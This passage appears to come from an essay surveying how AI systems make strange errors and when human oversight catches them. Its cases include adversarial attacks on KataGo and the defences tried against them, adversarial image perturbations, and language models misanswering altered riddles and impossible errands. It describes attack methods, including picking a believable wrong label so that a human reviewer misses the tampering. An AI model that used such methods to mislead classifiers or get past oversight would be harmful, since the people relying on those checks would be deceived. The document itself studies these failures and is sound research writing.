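Wu had already begun the first defence in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-picked positions with circular groups. KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary but still lost to new ones.

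For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of attack and counter-attack. In each round KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

For the third defence, the researchers trained a new program from scratch around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbouring patches. The new program won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it reaches the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits.

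| Program | Attack by a newly trained adversary | Visits per move | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
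| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't need a ring, the adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back. It can't, because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board. One of the adversary's dead groups becomes alive again, and KataGo's position collapses. KataGo's network receives a signal marking the moves this rule forbids, and the sacrifice would have gained nothing even without the rule.

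Wu added positions from the gift attack and a newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, and the researchers then found another cyclic attack. *Beyond the Board* reports that the cyclic adversary that beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits won 27% at 65,536 visits. The next adversary won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits, so the extra training had not made KataGo reliably harder to beat.

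The defences did make attacks harder. In the nine-round experiment the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side, and the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games once KataGo had 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, which gives them some hope that training on a large enough collection of attacks would work. But the successful new attacks were mostly small variations on the old one, with a longer ring or a different cluster of stones inside it. A person would find these variations about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had apparently learned to handle the rings it had encountered without learning the general idea.

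### Why rings cause trouble

Wang and colleagues report Wu's hypothesis that the network works out a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would return to its starting point, and the network would count the same liberties again. The ring would then seem very safe, however few liberties it had.

Wang and colleagues have some good evidence that the ring itself matters. They took positions with a ring and changed one or two stones to break it, without changing the best move or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that double counting can't fully explain the failure, because KataGo solves simpler problems about liberties inside a group. Wu replied that KataGo solves them when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, as the double-counting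 hypothesis predicts.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu adds that a common rule of thumb for telling real eyes from false ones fails for groups that form a loop. People also misjudge these groups at first, but usually understand them after a few examples. The network needs many more examples, and such groups rarely appear in its practice games.

The vision transformer's losses are evidence against convolutional networks being the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore strange positions. They have not shown this, since the transformer also learned by self-play. Testing it would require an equally strong program trained another way.

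Search doesn't fix the problem because it depends on the same network to decide which moves to explore, and can therefore miss a capture only a few moves away. The adversary also learned to set its traps further ahead. In the games it won against KataGo with ordinary amounts of search, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came about 6 moves beforehand on average. Against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was about 8.

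KataGo has improved since these experiments. Wu says it now correctly judges the vast majority of the circular positions it used to get wrong. But Wu calls the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations of ring size, liberties and neighbouring groups to cover them all with examples. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not hold for today's KataGo.

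### Blunders without a hostile opponent

KataGo's 97% loss rate against an opponent trained to cause the error doesn't measure how often it makes that error against someone who is just trying to play well. Ordinary opponents don't spend thousands of processor-days looking for a weakness. When Wang and colleagues published their attack, people had been using KataGo for years to practise and to analyse games, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited its difficulty with rings of stones. Similarly, the rate at which doctored pictures fool image-recognition software doesn't measure how often the software fails on ordinary pictures.

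Top programs have also blundered in ordinary matches. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee won the fourth game after wedging a stone into the middle of AlphaGo's position at move 78, a move that AlphaGo had rated as very unlikely. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79. AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. It then played several moves that looked senseless to commentators, and eventually resigned.

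Lee had no copy of AlphaGo to practise against and won with a brilliant but legitimate move. A human check would probably not have saved the game for AlphaGo. Its decisive mistake, at move 79, was hard even for professionals to recognise, and it was already in serious trouble when it played the moves that anyone could have recognised as nonsense.

Wang and colleagues list other weaknesses that appear in normal play. One is the ladder, a chase across the board that is often the first tactic a beginner learns. Each player has only one way to continue at each step, but the result can depend on a stone in the opposite corner, and programs sometimes get it wrong even with thousands of visits. Programs also occasionally miss that a player can capture a very large group on the next move, which an intermediate player would notice. Wu reduced both problems in KataGo with hand-written code that works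 out ladders and counts liberties for the network, a kind of repair that is possible only after somebody has noticed the weakness.

Other errors are invisible to people. Wu has used KataGo to build a library of openings for the 9-by-9 board. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that further analysis left most of the drawn lines unchanged but greatly changed the evaluation of some side variations. No club player would have spotted the mistaken evaluations at a glance, and finding them took a lot of extra computing.

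Chess engines also have a well-known weakness in judging fortresses, positions where the weaker side draws by setting up a barrier that the stronger side can't break through. An engine may keep scoring such a position as nearly won because it counts the extra pieces, while an experienced player can see that neither side can make progress.

These examples show that strong programs can make gross errors without a hostile opponent, but not how often they do. KataGo probably makes them very rarely in ordinary play. Such errors matter more in fields like fraud detection, where somebody profits from finding a weakness and exploiting it repeatedly.

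### The dispute over "superhuman"

Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman because it plays far better than the best people in normal games. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that the word probably doesn't apply, because strong human players can beat the strongest programs.

People usually describe playing strength with a single number, which is part of the problem. On the Elo scale, which turns results into ratings, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it about 620 points ahead, making it by far the stronger player. But its results against the public are those of a novice. A rating predicts results well only when players who beat strong opponents also beat weak ones.

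Tseng and colleagues define a separate standard called human robustness. A program meets this standard if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not. KataGo does not meet it, even though it beats professionals.

A match in July 2026 gives a better idea of KataGo's advantage in normal play. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, lost the first of three games against KataGo and won the other two, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다*. The terms strongly favoured Shin. He started with two handicap stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. In the second game, Shin chose a complicated opening that quickly filled part of the board, to leave KataGo less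 room to catch up.

The world's best player needed a two-stone head start to win by normal means, while Pelrine gave an earlier KataGo-based program a nine-stone head start and still won by exploiting rings. "Superhuman" fairly describes KataGo's usual strength, but it doesn't mean that a person could never catch its mistakes.

### When a watcher should intervene

A club player who watched KataGo's games and could veto its moves could have spotted the danger to the ring before move 189. In ordinary positions, though, the same player's vetoes would nearly always be wrong, because many of the program's best moves look strange. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of the 2016 match was one of the best of the match, but it looked like a mistake to professional commentators, and a club player with a veto would very likely have stopped it.

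The value of the check depends heavily on how often rings come up. Suppose that in normal play KataGo loses one game in 10,000 by neglecting a ring, that the watcher prevents nine in ten of these losses, and that each wrong veto lowers KataGo's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. The watcher then raises KataGo's chance of winning by 0.009 percentage points per game, and about one wrong veto every 550 games would cancel that gain. Against the cyclic adversary, which wins 97% of games, the same watcher would add about 87 percentage points per game, most of which would remain even after several wrong vetoes.

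A workable rule would therefore limit the veto to large groups in danger of capture. The watcher would have to name the group and show, move by move, how the opponent could capture it; disliking KataGo's move would not be enough. The watcher could play those moves out on a spare board and run KataGo on the resulting positions. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually collapses just before a real capture, so it should collapse here too if the warning is sound. If it stays high right up to the supposed capture, the watcher has probably misjudged the position.

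The rule should also apply only when KataGo is far ahead, as it usually is in these games. An unnecessary defensive move then gives up a few points of a huge lead, while neglecting a ring can lose the game. There is some indirect evidence that this would help. Wang and colleagues found that an early, weaker version of KataGo sometimes escaped a related attack because it played more defensive moves when it was well ahead. It did not seem to detect the trap, and many of those moves were unnecessary, but some happened to save the group.

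This rule would miss the gift attack, at least at the start. Giving up two stones is often good play, so a watcher who vetoed every sacrifice that looked pointless would block many good moves. By the time a large group was visibly in danger, it might be too late to save.

Software can also apply a rule this specific. Wu could add a detector for rings of stones to KataGo, much as hand-written code already handles ladders. A human watcher would then be useful mainly for weaknesses nobody has described yet. The watcher would have no known pattern to look for, but could still be required to demonstrate the capture on the board before overruling the program.

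## Image recognition: confident mistakes on pictures people find easy

A human check should work much better for image recognition than for Go. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a school bus, but a person correcting a Go program has to read the board better than a program that beats champions.

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and outputs a raw score for each label on a fixed list. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, including many dog breeds, vehicles and household objects.

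### What the scores mean

Classifiers usually turn their raw scores into percentages with the softmax formula:

p(label) = exp(raw score of that label) / sum of exp(raw score) over all labels

If cat, fox and lynx have raw scores of 5, 4 and 3 and there are no other labels, the cat gets 67%. Doubling the raw scores to 10, 8 and 6 raises that to 87% without changing the ranking, so the percentage depends on the scale of the raw scores. Training pushes the percentages towards real frequencies on the training pictures, but that may not carry over to other pictures. Checking whether answers given 90% are right nine times in ten means collecting many pictures with that percentage and counting the right answers. The result is only a guide to similar pictures.

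Softmax probabilities also add up to 100% when none of the likely labels is right. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) describes a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. A standard network gave it 63.9% for Indian elephant, 26.4% for indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% for black swan, which left about 0.1% for all other labels, including every kind of cat.

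### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that tiny changes to a picture can change a network's answer. They started with a picture that the network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. They made AlexNet, then a leading classifier, label a series of pictures as ostriches. The average change, measured on 64 pictures, was about 0.65% of the full brightness range, a difference people can hardly see.

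The pattern of the change matters much more than its size. In tests on handwritten digits, tailored changes reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits barely readable to people, yet the network still got 51% of them right. Some tailored changes also fooled networks they weren't designed for. A second network misclassified 20% of the digits altered to fool one small network, but made no errors on digits with stronger random noise.

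Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes to an image can fool a network because it largely adds up weighted pixel values. An attacker can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that favours the wrong label, and the effects accumulate. If the weights average 0.1 in size and each pixel changes by 0.01, the raw score moves by 1 with 1,000 pixels and by 100 with 100,000. The effects of random noise mostly cancel out because it shifts some pixels towards the wrong label and others away from it.

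This explanation also led to a fast way to produce such pictures. One network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence score of 97.6% on its wrong answers. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits easily. Training on altered digits cut the error rate to 17.9%, but the remaining wrong answers still had an average confidence score of 81.4%.

### Ordinary photographs and odd poses

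Classifiers also fail on photographs that nobody has altered. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 such photographs in a test set called ImageNet-A. They chose 200 categories that nobody should confuse, downloaded pictures from sites such as Flickr, deleted those that a standard network, ResNet-50, got right, and picked clear pictures by hand from the rest. Another network, DenseNet-121, got about 2% of the final set right, although ordinary classifiers usually get 90% or more on normal pictures from the same categories. The researchers estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right.

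The 2% figure doesn't measure how often classifiers fail in normal use. For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, a rule limiting repeated kinds of confusion cut these to 1,452, and the researchers kept 80. They say they could have selected hundreds more, but even that would have been a small fraction of the original photographs.

The failures are often bizarre. In a series of video frames, classifiers labelled a swimming alligator a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

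In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested the Inception-v3 image classifier on 30 detailed computer models of vehicles and street objects. From ordinary angles, it named 83% correctly. When the researchers placed and rotated the objects at random, it named the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time. Some of these objects were far from the camera, so people might have missed a few as well. But a turn of about 8 to 10 degrees could cause a mistake, and the classifier also failed on real photographs of vehicles in unusual positions.

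Wrong answers tended to have lower confidence scores, with a median of 0.21 compared with 0.41 for right answers, but many still scored high. Together, the 30 objects received 797 different wrong labels with scores of 0.7 or more. Adding odd poses to the training data did not help much with new objects of the same kinds, so the network had apparently learned particular views instead of what a bus, for example, looks like in general.

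### Texture, background and patterns people don't use

The cat with elephant skin suggests one cause of these mistakes. People mostly recognise objects by shape, while the networks that Geirhos and Michaelis tested relied more on texture. The same kind of network relied on shape after training on pictures with replaced textures, so the reliance on texture comes at least partly from the training pictures.

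Researchers measure reliance on texture with pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) report a shape bias of 96% for people and 60% for a large version of OpenCLIP, a model trained on two billion captioned pictures. The image generator Imagen, used as a classifier, reaches 99%, so not all vision models rely heavily on texture.

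Backgrounds mislead classifiers too. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that networks associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. These associations are often useful, but they can mislead a network when the feeder is empty. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reduced the influence of the background by using software that locates an object before naming it. These systems did much better than the classifiers they were built on, and one got 53.95% of ImageNet-A right.

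Texture and background don't explain why invisible changes fool networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that pictures contain faint patterns that predict the right label but that people can't interpret. To test this, they altered pictures so that a network mistook, say, a dog for a cat, and then labelled those pictures as cats. A new network trained on such pictures could recognise cats in ordinary photographs, so the invisible changes must have contained useful information about cats.

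This would explain why one altered picture can fool several networks, since they have all learned the same faint patterns. It also fits Goodfellow and colleagues' account of how many small changes add up. The patterns may not be entirely unfamiliar to people, though. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the changes computed for many networks can reveal recognisable shapes, such as a frog.

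### Measuring error overlap

Counting how often people and classifiers agree isn't enough to show how far their errors overlap, because two accurate judges agree on most pictures even if their mistakes are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore used a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

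Two judges agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 90% of the time and they agree on 90% of pictures. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pictures and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. Kappa, which compares actual agreement with expected agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

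In 100 pictures, these two judges are both wrong on 5, and each is wrong alone on another 5, so the second judge is right on half of the first one's errors. In general, if both have accuracy *a*, the second is right on a fraction *a*(1 − κ) of the first one's errors. The table applies this formula to published values of kappa, assuming both judges are 90% accurate. The first three rows come from pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, and the others from an average over 17 sets of distorted or restyled pictures, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

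| Pair of judges | Kappa | Share of one judge's errors that the other gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 | 60% |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.07 | 84% |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a brain-inspired network | 0.71 | 26% |
| OpenCLIP and a person | 0.28 | 65% |
| Imagen and a person | 0.31 | 62% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures and a person | 0.37 | 57% |

The older networks made many of the same errors as each other but shared almost none with people. A second network would therefore have been a poor check on the first, while a person could have corrected most of its errors.

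But low overlap between two judges' errors doesn't show who is right when they disagree. In the example, the judges disagree on 10 pictures and each is right on 5. If the second judge overrules the first every time, the number of errors stays the same. The check helps only if the reviewer can tell which answer is wrong, and that is easiest when the machine's label is absurd.

Newer models behave more like people. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The best models matched or beat the people's accuracy on most of the 17 picture sets. More accurate models also made more humanlike errors on five sets, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other twelve. The amount of training data seemed to matter most.

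Wolff and colleagues later found that blurring the pictures raised OpenCLIP's kappa from 0.28 to 0.37. They estimate that this halves the remaining gap between the model's overlap with people and the overlap between two people. Blurring removes fine detail, much as human vision does when people see a picture only briefly.

These differences are less certain than they look. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed the 2021 data and found margins of error so wide that no model was clearly separated from its neighbours in the ranking. On a newer set of distorted pictures, *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that models also made reliably different errors from people when reading charts, although the models it tested are now old.

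Kappa can also be low when a model's errors are perfectly humanlike. Suppose a person is right on 80% of pictures, a model is right on 95%, and the model fails only where the person fails. They agree on 85% of pictures and would be expected to agree on 77% by chance, so kappa is only 0.35. As models become more accurate than people, a low kappa becomes weaker evidence of strange mistakes.

The more AI errors overlap with human ones, the easier they are for a reviewer to anticipate. But reviewers are also less able to correct these humanlike mistakes, which Schneier and Sanders would prefer, because people are more likely to make them too.

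### How many serious errors were left

Some apparent errors result from flaws in the test. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined all 676 mistakes that a large classifier seemed to make on about 20,000 ImageNet pictures. One picture showed an unbaked bagel. Its official label was "dough", and the model's answer was "bagel". In another, the model classified a yellow car as a taxi, and the reviewers confirmed this by identifying the city from a bridge in the background and looking up its taxis.

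A panel of five researchers judged 378 of the 676 answers to be real errors. For the other 298, they decided that the answer was correct or unclear, or that the official label was faulty. The panel rated 155 of the errors as major, meaning that anyone who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. These major errors occurred on about 0.8% of the pictures. Most of the 378 errors were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of large white dog.

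In one of the major errors, the model labeled a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel. The ten most similar training pictures all showed shovels standing upright outdoors.

A better model made 249 real errors, about 89 of them major. Major errors became rarer, but their share of all errors did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The researchers also compiled 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong models made major errors. The best of the other models they tried got 42 of these right.

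On a subset of 1,000 pictures, both models beat the best human labeller overall, scoring 97.8% and 98.6% against the human's 97.4%. The human was slightly ahead on objects, at 99.0%, but well behind on animals and other organisms. Letting that person replace either model's answers whenever they disagreed would have slightly lowered its accuracy, even though the models still made mistakes that anyone could see.

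A veto looks better, though the margin is narrow. A reviewer who checked all 20,000 answers and caught nine in ten of the 155 major errors would prevent about 140 errors, after looking at more than 140 pictures for each one. If all errors did equal harm, wrongly rejecting 0.7% of the right answers would cancel the gain. The panel judged severity by how obvious an error was and did not measure harm, so the audit can't show whether the checking would be worth the effort.

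### Whether the same changes affect people

Other researchers have questioned whether people are immune to altered pictures. In Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), participants saw pictures that a machine had mislabeled and tried to guess the label it had given. The pictures ranged from patterns like television static to handwritten digits and objects in odd poses. People guessed the machine's label more often than chance, which suggests that they can notice some of the features that led to it.

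*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this. It found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly across people and pictures. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on things like colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When experiments controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that subtle changes designed to mislead networks also slightly influence people's judgements. But this slight influence is very different from a network confidently mistaking an elephant for a clock. People who can guess the machine's label are no worse as reviewers, as long as they still see an elephant.

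### Extra legs and extra stripes

Vision-language models, which can answer written questions about pictures instead of only choosing from a list of labels, still make a similar kind of mistake when a familiar thing has an unfamiliar detail. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of the time on altered pictures, such as a five-legged puma and an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. Their average accuracy was 17.05% on the altered ones and 2.12% on animals with an extra leg.

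About three-quarters of the models' answers about the altered pictures would have been right for the normal versions, such as four legs for a puma. Asking the models to double-check hardly helped. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38%, probably because it made the subject less recognisable. For the animals, a simple test on the output of the models' image-processing part detected the extra leg with 95% accuracy. That output therefore contained the information, but the models did not use it in their answers.

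Some of the questions were hard, such as counting the lines on an altered Go board, so the overall score exaggerates the contrast with people. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison, mostly with small counts. It tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one altered. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People who saw each picture for a few seconds got 98.9% and 97.5%. These figures come from majority votes among 25 people, so a single reviewer would probably do somewhat worse.

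| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | not listed here | 64.6% |

In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count. They were much more likely to do this when something was missing than when something was extra. That is a bad sign for uses such as factory inspection, where the system may need to notice a missing part.

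The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning for the main test. Turning it on raised accuracy by only 3.8 points on average in the four models they tried, and warning the models that some pictures were altered raised it by 4.3 points. The test included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 but not the strongest models of late 2026, although Kelly and colleagues found that counting objects was still a weak point for newer models. The rise from 17% to 49.5% between the two studies doesn't measure progress, because the studies used different pictures and Alzahrani and colleagues' main test was multiple-choice.

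### What a glance would catch

A reviewer who sees the picture next to the answer should catch most of the absurd errors, such as the alligator labelled as a cliff, the elephant-skinned cat and the five-legged puma. People recognise common objects in a fraction of a second and can count an animal's legs in a few seconds. But they would miss many mix-ups between dog breeds, and few would notice an extra line on a Go board.

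Reviewers need to see the picture itself, because a model that miscounts usually gives the expected number. If it answers "four legs" for a picture that shows a different number, the error is obvious next to the picture, but a reviewer who only scans a spreadsheet of answers for odd values would approve it.

Deliberate tampering is harder to catch. A reviewer would notice a bus labelled as an ostrich, even without seeing how the picture had been changed. But Szegedy and colleagues' method lets the attacker choose the label, and an attacker who expects a human check can choose a believable one, so a reviewer with a veto protects mainly against careless attackers.

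Often nobody checks the pictures. At two seconds per picture, checking a million would take one person about 556 hours, and a driverless car has to act before anyone could review what its cameras have detected. Many systems also show people only their alerts. Security staff who review a weapon detector's alerts can cancel a false alarm over a bag of crisps, but they would not see a gun that the detector missed.

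An organisation can estimate how many errors it is missing by having people check a random sample of pictures the system passed without an alert. If 0.8% of the answers were serious errors, as in the ImageNet audit, a sample of 1,000 would contain about eight. Errors as rare as one in 100,000 would almost never turn up in a sample of that size.

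## Altered riddles and the car-wash question: answering the familiar problem

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four AI assistants about a plan to wash a car and asked whether to walk or drive to the car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. Like the models that counted four legs on a five-legged puma, the assistants gave the answer that is usually right, since walking makes sense for most errands 50 metres away.

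In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for the AI company Opper. On a single try, 42 chose walking. When Wunderlich asked each model ten times, five were right every time and 33 were never right. Nearly all the wrong answers gave the same reasons, such as the short distance, saving fuel and helping the environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the wash, but still chose walking. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the first try, but only because it reasoned that producing the food needed to fuel the walk would pollute more than driving. It made the same argument on the next ten tries and chose walking each time.

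A polling company put the same question to 10,000 people, who had to press one of two buttons, and 71.5% chose driving. The other 28.5% made the same mistake as the models, though some of them may have pressed a button without thinking.

### A textbook answer to a different question

On the car-wash question, models follow a general habit of recommending walking for short distances. Altered versions of famous puzzles can trigger a much more specific answer. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious.

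One was the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used to demonstrate a common mistake about probability. It describes Linda as a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Option A is that she is a bank teller, and option B is that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people think B is more probable, but it can't be, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

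The altered version adds a sentence to the description stating that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and option B now states only that. B is therefore certain. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), still chose A. Its answer went as follows:

1. It identified the question as a version of the Linda problem and listed the two options of the "classic form", including the old option B.
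2. It stated that "the correct answer is always option A", because adding a condition can never make an event more likely. The rule is true but irrelevant, since the new option B doesn't add a condition to option A.
3. It explained that people prefer the old option B because it fits Linda's profile better.
4. It concluded that Linda is more probably a bank teller.

The answer never used the added sentence. Every step would have been correct for the original puzzle, so someone who read only the answer would find a competent explanation of a well-known fallacy.

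A model can also reach the right answer this way. In another puzzle, chameleons of three colours live on an island, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The altered version starts with 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons and asks whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. o1 answered yes, but it used the original puzzle's proof of impossibility. It calculated a quantity that no meeting can change, found that this didn't rule out an all-maroon island, and concluded that such an island was possible, which doesn't follow.

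o1 solved 87% of the original puzzles but only 60% of the trivial ones. OpenAI's later o3 had a smaller gap, at 88% and 74%, while the older GPT-4o fell from 75% to 20%. These scores don't show how models handle altered questions in general, because the people who altered the puzzles had instructions to keep trying until large models got them wrong.

Malek and colleagues also moved 64 of the trivial puzzles to new settings, for example turning the chameleons into football fans. Every model did better on the reworded versions, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%. This suggests that the familiar wording had triggered the old answers. But they accepted a rewording only if the model that wrote it could also solve it, so the reworded puzzles were probably easier for models from the start.

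*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles. The best of the 11 models tested were nearly perfect on the originals, but the models did significantly worse than people on the altered versions.

### Alice's sisters and the small kiwis

Two studies from 2024 had already questioned whether models reason through easy problems. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues asked models questions such as "Alice has four brothers and one sister. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is two, because Alice is also his sister. GPT-4o did best, answering about two-thirds of the questions correctly, while many models were almost always wrong. Changing only the numbers could greatly change a model's accuracy, and the models often confidently defended their wrong answers.

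Later reasoning models do much better on the basic question. But the question and its answer have been online since 2024, so a newer model's correct answer may be memorized.

The other study, *GSM-Symbolic* by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, used GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, making 50 tests of 100 questions. Most of the 25 models they tried did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and each model's score varied from test to test. The researchers took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

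Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that chance alone would produce much of this variation. Suppose a model has a fixed 80% chance of solving each question. Its score on a test of 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, so scores between about 72 and 88 are unremarkable. They also pointed out that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. For most models, they added, the fall in accuracy was too small to rule out chance.

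The criticism applies much less to the study's other test, which added an irrelevant clause to each problem. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by 17.5 points for o1-preview, the least affected model, and by about 65 points for the most affected. Those drops are too large to be chance. However, a pupil who has learned that every number in a school problem matters might also subtract the five kiwis.

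Malek and colleagues ran a similar test on later models by adding 60 irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems about people exchanging things. Scores fell from 50% to 45% for o1 and from 75% to 50% for DeepSeek's R1. Each setting had only 20 problems, so neither drop is clear evidence of a weakness.

### Impossible errands

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, put impossible tasks inside ordinary planning requests. One item from their test, SaliTrap, asks how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, at most 8 kilograms at a time, and what the trips cost at 8 yuan each. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel. Other items involve paying a supermarket with amusement-park tokens and studying to improve the result of an exam that is already over.

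The researchers gave 1,145 such items to 12 models. A model counted as avoiding the trap only if it pointed out the problem and refused to make the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding 54.8% of the traps, and eight of the 12 models avoided fewer than 30%. GLM-5.1 mentioned the problem but made the plan anyway in 44% of its answers. Those answers count as failures, but the user can still read the warning, so the failure rates overstate the danger.

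The rates also don't describe everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept only items that had made a model fail. They tried each draft on a strong model and rewrote it to hide the trap better if the model spotted it. They didn't test people, so nobody knows how many readers would miss the funnel among all the weights, prices and walking speeds.

The models usually had the knowledge they needed. Wu and colleagues took the answers in which four models had mentioned the problem but made the plan anyway. They then asked those models directly whether the underlying claim was realistic, for example whether an open funnel can hold sand. All four gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test left out answers in which a model had missed the problem completely.

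Telling the models to check first whether the tools and materials could do the job raised GLM-5.1's avoidance rate from 26% to 57% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13% to 43%. But every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that rejected every request with a plausible objection would get a perfect score.

### Instructions that help, until they don't

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested which instructions would get Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer the car-wash question correctly, running 20 trials of each. With no instructions, the model was never right. Telling it that the user's car was parked in the driveway at home, along with other facts about the user, raised its accuracy to 30%. Telling it instead to write out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised accuracy to 85%. With this instruction, the model described the task as getting the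 car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

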